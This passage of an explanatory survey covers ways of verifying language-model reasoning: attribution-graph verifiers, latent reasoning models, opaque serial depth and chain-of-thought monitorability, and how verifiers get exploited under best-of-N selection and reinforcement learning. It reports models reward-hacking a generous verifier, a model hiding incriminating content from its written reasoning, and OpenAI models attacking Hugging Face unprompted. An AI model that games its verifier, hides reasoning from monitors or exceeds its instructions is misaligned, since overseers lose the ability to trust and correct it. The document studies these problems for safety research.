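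### From the graph to a verdict

CRV keeps at most 4,096 features per graph, then prunes the graph to the parts that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the next token. Influence includes indirect paths. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, A is the table of edge weights, made positive and scaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The influence along all paths is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

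The A² term covers paths of two edges, so a path with weights 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. On the word problems, around 1,750 to 2,750 features typically remain after pruning, according to a conference poster by Zhao and colleagues. Graphs of that size are too large for a person to read for every step.

CRV therefore summarises each graph as a list of numbers. Some describe the graph as a whole, including the number of features and the probability of the likeliest next token. Others describe how active and influential the features are, and which layers they are in. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected and the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output. These numbers go to a classifier made of a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of those before it.

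The summary leaves out what the features mean. The classifier can detect that one feature is unusually active, but not that the feature represents multiplication. In the invented graph above, the summary would omit the clue, which is a 4 where there should be a 6.

On arithmetic, the graph's shape also mattered less than the activity and influence of its features. Removing the numbers about activity and influence lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.883, while removing those about shape lowered it only to 0.909.

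The poster shows five numbers that differ between correct and wrong steps on the word problems, and the total count of active features differs most. But if 128 features are active per token in each of 32 layers, this total is 4,096 times the number of tokens, so it mostly measures length. The totals on the poster, from about 0.5 to 2 million, correspond to texts of roughly 120 to 490 tokens. Some of CRV's accuracy on word problems may therefore come from how much text preceded the step. Subhnil and colleagues found that a rule based only on trace length could match a probe, so a similar baseline would be useful here. On arithmetic, CRV kept its lead among expressions with the same number of operations, which makes length a less likely explanation there, though the step's position in the trace could still matter.

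### How well CRV finds wrong steps

The tests used generated arithmetic expressions, generated Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", and GSM8K word problems. Llama 3.3 70B judged each step. For the generated tasks, a program also checked whether the expression remaining after each step still had the right value, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which both methods agreed.

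They discarded everything after the first wrong step, so the faulty pens trace would contribute only the line with the 84. People who checked about 700 steps had agreed with the judge 84 percent of the time and with one another 87 percent. Most disagreements were about steps that followed an error.

The table compares CRV with the best of ten baselines on each measure. The baselines use the model's output probabilities or hidden states. The false-alarm columns give the share of correct steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the wrong ones. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC about equal to the share of wrong steps.

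| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | False alarms, best baseline | False alarms, CRV | PR-AUC, CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 63% | 37% | 0.289 |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 88% | 79% | 0.010 |
| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 86% | 80% | 0.143 |

CRV beats every baseline on every measure, but its false-alarm rates are too high for most uses. Among 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 are wrong. At 95 percent detection, CRV catches 11 of them but also flags 366 correct steps, so only about 3 percent of its flags are right. On word problems, it flags about 81 percent of all steps, and 7.8 percent of those are wrong, barely above the 6.6 percent error rate across all steps.

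CRV may be better at recognizing correct steps than at detecting wrong ones. When Zhao and colleagues projected the summaries onto two dimensions, the wrong steps fell within the region of correct steps, but part of that region contained only correct steps. On arithmetic, CRV could accept 63 percent of the correct steps while missing 5 percent of the errors.

The Boolean results are the least certain because only about 250 of the 126,624 steps are wrong, which leaves about 50 wrong steps in the test set. The choice of classifier also affects the figures. A different tree-based classifier raised PR-AUC on arithmetic to 0.437, and logistic regression raised AUROC on word problems to 0.738. None of the ten baselines is a PRM, so the experiment doesn't show whether examining the computation works better than having another model check the text.

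### Errors look different in different tasks

Zhao and colleagues also trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean logic | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| Word problems | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |
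| Best baseline | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. Only the one trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean logic beat the best baseline, and two others did worse than guessing. The weak transfer between arithmetic and GSM8K word problems is particularly discouraging, since the solutions to those problems consist largely of arithmetic.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns, and that one classifier can learn several of them. The second conclusion holds for arithmetic and word problems, but on Boolean logic, training on all three tasks lowered AUROC from 0.759 to 0.652.

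### Why the simple probes scored near chance

The two probe baselines did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56. This is surprising given that ReProbe had a PR-AUC of 0.673 on Qwen3-8B's GSM8K steps, where the error rate was about the same as here. CRV's PR-AUC on Llama's steps was 0.143.

The probes in Zhao and colleagues' comparison received the hidden states of a single layer, averaged over all the tokens in the step, whereas Ni and colleagues used every token's states from every layer. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also tried using the last token alone, which did slightly worse.

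Zhao and colleagues selected the layer that worked best on a small validation set. For Boolean logic and word problems this was layer 0, which contains only the representations of the individual tokens, before the model has computed anything. A probe on the average of these representations can detect which words and numbers are in the step, but not their order. This layer is unlikely to be the most informative, and the selection was probably close to random because there were so few wrong steps to learn from. Ni and colleagues reduced this problem by giving wrong steps extra weight in training.

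Zhao and colleagues may also have used harder test steps. They kept only first errors, while Ni and colleagues labeled every step, including those that build on an earlier mistake and may be easier to recognise as wrong. The two studies also used different models and judges.

The weak probes therefore don't show that the graph contains information hidden states lack. A transcoder computes its features from hidden states, so a strong enough probe with access to all the layers could in principle learn nearly everything CRV uses. A ReProbe-style probe trained on the same Llama steps would have been a better comparison. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) can test more directly whether a graph adds information. It computes numbers from a graph of the model's attention and appends them to the input of four other verifiers, so any improvement must come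 from the graph.

### Correcting a step by changing one feature

A developer can trace a suspicious number in CRV's summary back to a feature and change that feature, which is much harder with an ordinary probe. Zhao and colleagues describe two cases in which changing a feature corrected a wrong step, but they give no success rate.

In the first case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the other 7 first. CRV flagged the step. Using the classifier's most important numbers, the researchers identified an unusually active feature in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the error and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

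In the second case, the expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). Llama computed 41, then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. The researchers increased the activity of a multiplication feature just before the faulty step, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead, giving −41.

These results show that the features affect what the model writes, but they are weaker evidence that CRV found the cause of the errors. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, so setting this one to zero is close to blocking the word "Multiply". The only other operation left in the first expression was the addition, which happened to be correct. A stronger test would apply the same change to many expressions, including some where multiplication should come first, and compare the effects with those of changing other features.

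The pens error would be harder to fix this way. Llama would have chosen the right operation but miscalculated, so the researchers would have to change features for digits. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91.

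### When the replacement model differs from the original

CRV's graphs describe Llama only as well as the transcoders imitate it. Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time on prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

To study a particular text, they add the transcoders' errors back in so that the two models' outputs match exactly. The errors appear in the graph as error nodes, whose origins the graph does not explain. In one comparison, 61 percent of the influence from input to output went entirely through readable features when each transcoder could write to all later layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the type that CRV uses, the figure was 37 percent. Llama's figure may differ, but much of the computation in CRV's graphs could well be unexplained.

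Two models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside both models. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over the following layers.

Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a model multiplies 9 by 24 because it used the number of classes instead of the number of boxes. The graph would show a 9 feeding into the multiplication, but not why the model attended to the number of classes. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

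Transcoders can imitate a model more closely if they have less of it to imitate. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) start from the MLPs of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and train transcoders to imitate only what reasoning training changed. The replacement's most likely next token differed from the real reasoning model's 9 to 14 percent of the time, and the replacement could write coherent traces thousands of tokens long. But its features would reveal little about how the model computes 4 × 24, because the ordinary model could presumably do that already.

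The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues call CRV "too computationally intensive to be intended as a practical, drop-in verifier" and present it as a research tool. Every new model needs its own transcoders, and every step needs its own graph. The researchers estimate that the whole process takes orders of magnitude more resources than methods based on outputs or hidden states. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in the reasoning, which should reduce the number of graphs.

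### The parts a model uses to check itself

CRV checks the computation behind a step for signs of error. Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that verify its own work. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target, such as 20, 14 and 40 into 28. After each attempt, the model writes either "this works" or, for example, "not 28".

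The model has 576 *attention heads*, the units that select which earlier tokens the model draws on. When an attempt was correct, 33 of them directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the question. In 300 problems that the model had solved, switching off these 33 heads, or just three of them, almost always made it label its correct answer as wrong and keep trying.

Lee and colleagues found that other small sets of attention heads had the same effect, so they don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. When they switched off 351 heads in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the model first rejected the correct answer, but it usually then wrote something like "Wait" and accepted it.

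This kind of check compares a result with a number in the question, so it doesn't test the arithmetic. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the model writes that 40 − 14 − 20 is −10, although the answer is 6. It correctly notes that −10 is not 28 and moves on. If a miscalculation gave 28, the same check would presumably accept it. The pens problem gives no target to compare with, so these heads wouldn't help catch the 84.

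*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect arithmetic errors. The models judged solutions to simple addition problems, some of which contained a line such as 5 + 8 = 16. They relied heavily on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the numbers in the text with one another. The models do most of the addition in higher layers, so this comparison happens before the correct sum is fully available. A small model might therefore be able to work out that 4 × 24 is 96 and still accept 84 when it checks the line. Feeding information from the higher layers back into the lower ones made the models much better at detecting the errors.

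## Steps that are never written in words

PRMs, logic solvers and systems like interwhen take written steps as input, so they can catch an error only if it appears in the text. They can miss errors when a model's answer comes from a computation it did not write down. They also can't check the intermediate steps of *latent reasoning* models, which pass intermediate results on as vectors and write only the answer.

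### When the answer doesn't come from the written steps

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it describes the computation that produced the answer. The correct pens trace would be unfaithful if the model had seen the question in training and memorized the answer, 8. Every line would still pass a verifier, but passing would not be evidence that the model can solve such problems.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, measured how much of their written reasoning small models need. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to write out its steps, then cut the traces short at different points and made the model answer. On school arithmetic, the answer stopped changing after 91 percent of the steps, on average. On two sets of logic puzzles, the figures were 75 percent for ProsQA and 55 percent for PrOntoQA.

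PrOntoQA puzzles consist of statements such as "each yumpus is wooden", and the model has to decide whether a sentence like "Max is wooden" is true. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that every puzzle in the set can be solved with a shortcut, by repeatedly moving to the category that the question mentions most often. A model could therefore write six valid deductions but get its answer from counting words. They did not test whether the models do this.

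Models can also use a step that they never write. In Shalev Merin (2026), *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Qwen2.5-7B completes sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" by naming the capital without first writing the country. Shalev Merin took the part of the hidden state at the city's name that represents the country and replaced it with the same part from a city in another country. In 79 percent of cases, the answer changed to that other country's capital. So the model works out the country and uses it, but a verifier has no written step to check. The prompt didn't include an instruction to write the country, and the same thing could happen within a single line of a long trace.

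The evidence on the strongest models is less precise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports, without giving a rate, that the model controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

These findings don't give a single rate of unfaithfulness, and the rate should depend heavily on the task, because a model needs written steps more when it can't do the work internally. With Serval's ledger, for example, the model relied on its written count.

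### Three kinds of loop

*Coconut* feeds the last layer's hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token, so vectors take the place of written steps. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, a marker starts this process, the model runs through six vectors, and another marker switches it back to words for the answer. Training begins with a model that writes its steps, and replaces them with vectors stage by stage until no written steps are left.

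*CODI* uses the same loop, except that each vector first passes through a small extra network. The model learns to solve problems both with written steps and with vectors. Training pushes its hidden state just before the answer when it uses vectors towards its hidden state at the same point when it writes the steps out.

*Huginn*, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, loops through its layers instead of along the text. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) describes how the model starts with a set of random vectors and applies the same block of layers to them 32 times, using the question each time. A small decoder then turns the final vectors into words. Each pass revises the same vectors, so there is no reason to expect one pass to work out the number of pens bought and the next the number returned.

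Latent reasoning is attractive mainly because it takes less computation. The table gives Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results on an expanded version of GSM8K.

| Method | Correct, GPT-2 Small | Correct, Llama 3.2 1B | Tokens per problem, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% | 30.1% | 4 |
| Written steps | 41.6% | 59.4% | 30 |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 35.7% | 10 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 56.0% | 13 |

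CODI performs nearly as well as written reasoning with less than half the tokens. But some of the benefit over models that answer immediately comes from training on worked solutions, which those models never had. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer immediately, with written reasoning, and with Coconut's vectors, the vectors made almost no difference. GPT-2 Small solved 22.1 percent of the arithmetic problems with them and 22.4 percent without.

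On the logic puzzles, the latent models gave nearly the same answers even when the researchers removed all six vectors, so checking the vectors there would be pointless. The separately trained models do need them for arithmetic, so the tests below use arithmetic.

### Choosing among latent thoughts

Du and colleagues check Huginn's reasoning without trying to decode it. For each training question, they let Huginn produce five sequences of latent vectors from different random starting points. They train a small classifier to predict from a sequence whether the final answer is right. Its AUROC was close to 1 on SVAMP, a set of school problems, and about 0.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Accuracy rose as the classifier received more passes, but levelled off well before the last.

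*Latent Thinking Optimization* (LTO) uses the classifier's scores to choose among new attempts. It samples N sequences, picks one at random, and accepts it with probability

exp((r − r_max)/β),

where r is its score, r_max is the highest score in the sample and β controls how strict the choice is. If it rejects the sequence, it picks again. Suppose three attempts at the pens problem score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and β is 0.2. The acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so LTO ends up with the first attempt about 70 percent of the time, the second 26 percent and the third 4 percent.

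When β is near zero, the rule becomes best-of-N. Du and colleagues keep some randomness because the classifier makes mistakes, and always choosing the top-scoring attempt would favour those it overrates. The rule maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the choices depart from the model's original behaviour.

The table gives the percentage of problems that Huginn solved.

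| Dataset | Single attempt | Majority vote | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic (variants of GSM8K problems) | 26.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 |
| SVAMP | 51.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| MBPP | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.9 |

A majority vote weighted by the classifier's scores did almost as well, with 37.5 percent on GSM8K, so the gain comes mostly from the classifier rather than the acceptance rule.

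LTO raised accuracy on SVAMP by only 2 points, which is odd given the classifier's high AUROC. If the classifier could nearly always tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem, LTO should solve almost every problem that Huginn gets right at least once. For most problems, Huginn's attempts are probably either all right or all wrong, which would also explain why voting helps so little. In that case, the high AUROC comes largely from telling easy problems from hard ones, as seemed to be true of Yuan and colleagues' probe.

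LTO improved accuracy more on ordinary models, for which Du and colleagues treat the hidden states of successive layers as the latent thoughts. It raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8 to 56.5 percent, although majority voting alone reached 52.9 percent.

The classifier is closer to an outcome reward model than to a step verifier. Its labels come from final answers, so a low score doesn't show which pass went wrong. Du and colleagues also doubt that a single latent thought can be correct or incorrect on its own and define correctness only for the whole sequence.

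### Decoding a step and changing the question

Coconut and CODI are easier to examine step by step because they learn from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decode each vector with the calculation the model normally uses to choose its next word. The result is a ranked list of tokens that often includes numbers.

They first looked for solutions they already knew. For Coconut with GPT-2 Small, they found a complete correct solution among the ten likeliest tokens at each position for 93 percent of the problems the model answered correctly, though the search could take some of the numbers from the question. For the other three models, the rate was 65 to 71 percent. For wrong answers, it was 24 to 36 percent, and they found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8 percent of the time. Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut with GPT-2 Small, the rate fell from 99 percent with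 two steps to 38 percent with five.

A verifier doesn't have the solution in advance, so they also developed a test that works without one. Suppose the most likely whole number decoded from one vector in the pens problem is 96. The method searches for simple calculations that give 96, using numbers from the question, earlier results and other numbers decoded at the previous position. It finds 4 × 24. To test this, it changes one number in the question, runs the model again, and checks whether the same vector now decodes to the value this calculation predicts. It does this three times. The decoded values below are invented.

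| Change to the question | Predicted value | Decoded value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pens per box instead of 24 | 100 | 100 | Pass |
| 5 boxes instead of 4 | 120 | 120 | Pass |
| 23 pens per box instead of 24 | 92 | 90 | Fail |

The step passes if two successes out of three are enough, but not if all three are required. A failure doesn't prove the candidate wrong, because the model may have miscalculated the changed version. Once the method has a step for each result, it works backwards from the answer to assemble a complete solution. The solution counts as verified if every step in it is verified.

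The next step shows why the method needs problems whose numbers don't repeat. The school returns 96 ÷ 4 = 24 pens, but each box also holds 24 pens, so if a vector decodes to 24, the model may have done the division or copied the box size. Changing the box size to 28 doesn't help, since a quarter of 4 × 28 is also 28. Changing the number of boxes to 8 would help, because the correct answer becomes 192 ÷ 4 = 48. But if the method also replaces the 4 in the division with 8, it will predict 192 ÷ 8 = 24 and reject a correct step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore excluded problems with repeated numbers, along with those containing numbers that take more than one token, which left 460 of 1,319.

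In one problem the researchers tested, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have 1/10 of all the medals given out. One vector decoded to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. When the researchers changed the 10 to 20, the vector still decoded to 17, which counts against the second calculation. The second calculation passed one of three tests, while 22 − 5 passed all three.

For Coconut with GPT-2 Small, the method found a verified solution for 93 percent of right answers when each step had to pass one test, 84 percent when it had to pass two, and 67 percent for all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. With Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model trained in the same way, Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2 Small.

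The gap between right and wrong answers makes a missing solution a useful warning. Part of this gap probably comes from how the search works. If the vector decoded to 84, the search would find no candidate, because no calculation with two or three of the question's numbers gives 84. The method can't confirm a miscalculation, so it leaves the solution unverified.

Verification can, however, confirm correct arithmetic in a solution that takes the wrong approach. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The vectors decoded to 40 and then to 140, which would be right if she had lost $5 a week. Both calculations are valid and would presumably pass, although the answer is 60. A verified solution is a plausible account of what the model did, but someone still has to check whether the approach was right.

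### Readable values and used values

Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the values the researchers decoded. A hidden state can contain a value that has no effect on the answer, so a checker that reads a correct value, such as 96, may be reading a copy that the model doesn't use.

In Shalev Merin's question about capitals, a simple classifier can identify the country from the hidden state at the last word of the prompt 92 to 100 percent of the time, from the twelfth of the model's 28 layers onwards. But replacing the country there never changed the answer, and replacing the whole hidden state at that word had no effect through layer 20. The model uses the country three words earlier, at the city's name, but a classifier would identify it well at both places.

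When a probe can read a result, it may also be reading only the numbers the result depends on. To find out how much of a question remains in later hidden states, Shalev Merin made *minimal pairs*, here sets of ten questions that differ only in the last digit of one number. At the end of the prompt, a probe that compared the ten versions identified the digit 79 to 88 percent of the time on average in three models, and over 90 percent of the time in a fourth. A standard probe, which is given one question at a time, identified it at most 27 percent of the time, and at most 52 percent after training on about 45,000 questions. A value may therefore be present in the hidden states even when a standard probe fails to find it.

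The comparison also detected a colour word in an irrelevant sentence almost perfectly. If even an irrelevant word leaves a trace, a probe that seems to find 96 may be using traces of the 4 and the 24 and multiplying them itself.

Shalev Merin therefore designed a test with two versions of each problem, one that needs a + b and one that needs a − b. If the model computes the result, the sum should be easier to read in the first version and the difference in the second. The first form of this test failed its control because it did not detect the computation just before Qwen2.5-7B writes an intermediate result, when the model has certainly computed it.

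The hidden state contained a separate code for each pair of numbers, so a probe could learn any function of the pair. For 4 and 24, it could learn the product 96, the sum 28 or an arbitrary number equally well. Probes read four random functions with 99 to 100 percent accuracy, so high accuracy could not show which operation was the right one.

The replacement test measures how much of the variation in the hidden states each candidate explains, rather than how accurately a probe can read that candidate. It passed two new controls and gave no false positives in 420 simulations. But in small purpose-built models, it also gave a positive result at positions where the model did not use the value. So even a positive result on this test shows only that the value is present.

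To find out whether a model uses a value, researchers have to change the value and see whether the answer changes. Shalev Merin did this with Ouro-1.4B, another model that loops through its layers, on problems of the form a + b − c. The swap test detected the unwritten sum, though the sum explained less than 1 percent of the remaining variation. Replacing it changed the answer in about 4 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether Ouro uses the sum.

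Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a similar mismatch in CODI. They trained a three-layer model on a chain of calculations with remainders:

s₂ = s₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50), s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50).

The question gives s₁, x₂ and x₃, and the answer is s₃. The intermediate value s₂ is readable at all six latent steps. Liang and Pan then ran the model with a wrong x₂ and inserted hidden states from a correct run, one position at a time. Inserting the state at the marker before the first latent step could restore accuracy completely. The same change restored about 80 percent at the first latent step, 70 percent at the second, and nothing at the later steps.

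This doesn't quite prove that the later steps are unused, because the answer could still depend on the wrong value at the earlier ones. When Liang and Pan blocked every source of s₂ except one, any one of the first four latent steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Only the fifth and sixth seem unimportant in both experiments. A checker that decoded s₂ at the sixth step would have found the right value, but the value at that step hardly affects the answer.

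Some steps may never appear. CODI formed every intermediate value when the chain had two or three calculations, but in longer chains, including one of 31 calculations, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable.

The remainders help explain how this can work. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, which removes most of the information about earlier steps, so the model doesn't need it. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime such as 41, no information was lost in this way. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the last intermediate value was no longer readable either. A latent model can therefore reach a right answer without most of the steps a checker would look for.

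### How much a model can compute unseen

If stronger models move their reasoning into vectors, most of the verifiers described so far will be able to check only the answer. Developers would also lose a way to investigate what their models do. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told *Fortune* that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026).

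Kahn reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a loop like Huginn's in part of its architecture. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the loop to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies may take the technique further. Looped models are attractive because they can match ordinary ones with much less computation.

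*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in an ordinary model, information moves only upwards through the layers while the model produces a token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through a written token, so a calculation with more consecutive stages than the layers can hold must pass through the text.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token. Each operation takes at most two inputs, and operations that run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers has a depth of 3, because the model can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. The depth is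 at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

The result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a token if the model first learned its meaning from human text or similar material and training has not turned it into a code for something else. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training a model. An online version of the same work by Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, gives a rough formula for ordinary models:

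depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(length) + 17),

where width is the number of values in a hidden state, length is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Running all its layers three times per token would raise this to 14,760. A thousand Coconut steps would raise it to 4.9 million.

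No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, according to Redwood Research, and growth in model size alone would double the depth only every three to four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research thinks Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Greater depth might have contributed to making Astra's reasoning harder for people to monitor, but the cause is unclear.

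Depth limits what a model could do unseen, but it doesn't measure what the model actually does. A shallow model can write reasoning that nobody understands, and depth is designed not to account for this. Depth can also be too high for trivial reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 of its depth from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers, which could hardly hide any reasoning.

By Redwood Research's formula, one pass of GPT-2 Small has a depth of about 800, so six Coconut steps have a depth of about 4,800, roughly what the smallest Gemma 3 model can reach before it writes a token. The latent models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded therefore had no more room for hidden reasoning than a small ordinary model. Their results are weak evidence that the same methods could decode a model that runs for a thousand steps without writing anything.

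## Whether the checks hold when something works against them

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from reasoning that nobody selected or wrote to get past the verifier. In use, a verifier often faces such reasoning, even if nobody intends to fool it. Best-of-N sampling will sometimes keep a wrong trace because the verifier overrates it. Training a model to raise its score puts stronger pressure on the verifier, because the model can learn what the verifier overrates and produce it every time. A deliberate attacker can also use the result of each attempt to adapt the next one.

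A verifier can withstand one kind of pressure and fail under another, so *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models in three stages: rewording and planted errors, text optimised to raise the score, and reinforcement learning on the score.

### Picking the highest score

Best-of-N puts the least pressure on a verifier, and its effect can be calculated. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) derives an exact formula. Suppose a verifier gives each trace one of a few possible scores. Let w(s) be the share of traces with score s that are right, and Q(s) the probability that a trace scores s or lower. With N independent samples,

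P(chosen trace is right) = Σ w(s) × [Q(s)ᴺ − Q(s − 1)ᴺ],

where s − 1 stands for the next lower score. The part in brackets is the probability that s is the highest score in the sample. As N grows, at least one trace almost always gets the top score, so the result approaches the share of top-scoring traces that are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reaches the same limit.

More samples can therefore make the result worse. In this invented example, the verifier is less reliable at its highest score than at its middle one, perhaps because some wrong traces have a feature that it scores too highly.

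| Score | Share of all traces | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 45% | 80% |
| High | 5% | 60% |

A single trace is right 54 percent of the time. Picking the trace the verifier scores highest out of 4 raises this to 73 percent, but accuracy falls to 69 percent with 16 traces and 61 percent with 64. Sampling more traces can lower accuracy only if higher-scoring traces are sometimes less likely to be right. The verifier's AUROC stays at about 0.73 however many traces are sampled, and it barely reflects this problem because so few traces get the top score. Anyone planning to sample many traces should therefore check some of the top-scoring ones by hand.

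Selecting answers by a judge's score can also be no better than picking at random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four its top score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74.

### Training on a score that is too generous

Researchers usually find it hard to measure how much a model exploits a flawed verifier, because if they could compute the true quality of every output, they would not need the verifier. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute that quality. A list of rules determines whether an AI agent's tool call is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the type of data. The model receives the request,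 the rules and the decision, and has to explain the decision in two to four sentences. A program then lists the features the explanation mentions.

There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the program can try them all. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is *minimal* if this stops being true when any feature is left out. Precision is the share of the mentioned features that belong to some minimal set. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the explanation mentions, using whichever set fits best. The true quality is

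2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

minus deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

In the pens problem, the claim that the school bought 96 pens depends on the 4 boxes and the 24 pens in each. An explanation that also mentions the returned quarter and the 9 classes has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a quality of 0.67.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose explanations initially had an average quality of 0.73. After reinforcement learning on the exact measure, average quality on rule lists the model had not been trained on rose to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another, for a mean of 0.87.

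They then repeated the training with flawed verifiers while still recording the true quality. One flawed verifier checks only whether the mentioned features are sufficient, so it never lowers a score for irrelevant extra features. After the model was trained on it, the explanations scored 0.94, but their true quality had fallen to 0.67, and in a second run it ended at 0.64. The model had learned to mention more features, going from about 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. Its explanations did not become longer, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the change.

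A verifier that checks only whether an explanation states the right decision, much like an outcome check, failed in another way. This kind of training samples eight explanations at a time and updates the model using the differences between their scores. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update. True quality was 0.71 at the end of training.

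### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a way to identify bad verifiers without training a model on them. They generated test explanations that mention known features. Some explanations were accurate, some were incomplete and some were padded with every feature. They scored each one with both the flawed verifier and the exact measure.

The main result of this audit is the *selection error*, the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations that differ in quality. Ties count as half an error. A perfect ranking gives 0 and guessing gives 0.5. If explanations are graded only as right or wrong, selection error equals 1 minus AUROC. The audit also records whether the verifier's scores are on average above the true quality (a *generous* verifier) or below it (a *strict* one).

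| Verifier | Selection error | Average score minus true quality | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0 | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Groups some features together | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses an outdated rule list | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model lists the features | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.87 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.68, 0.65 |
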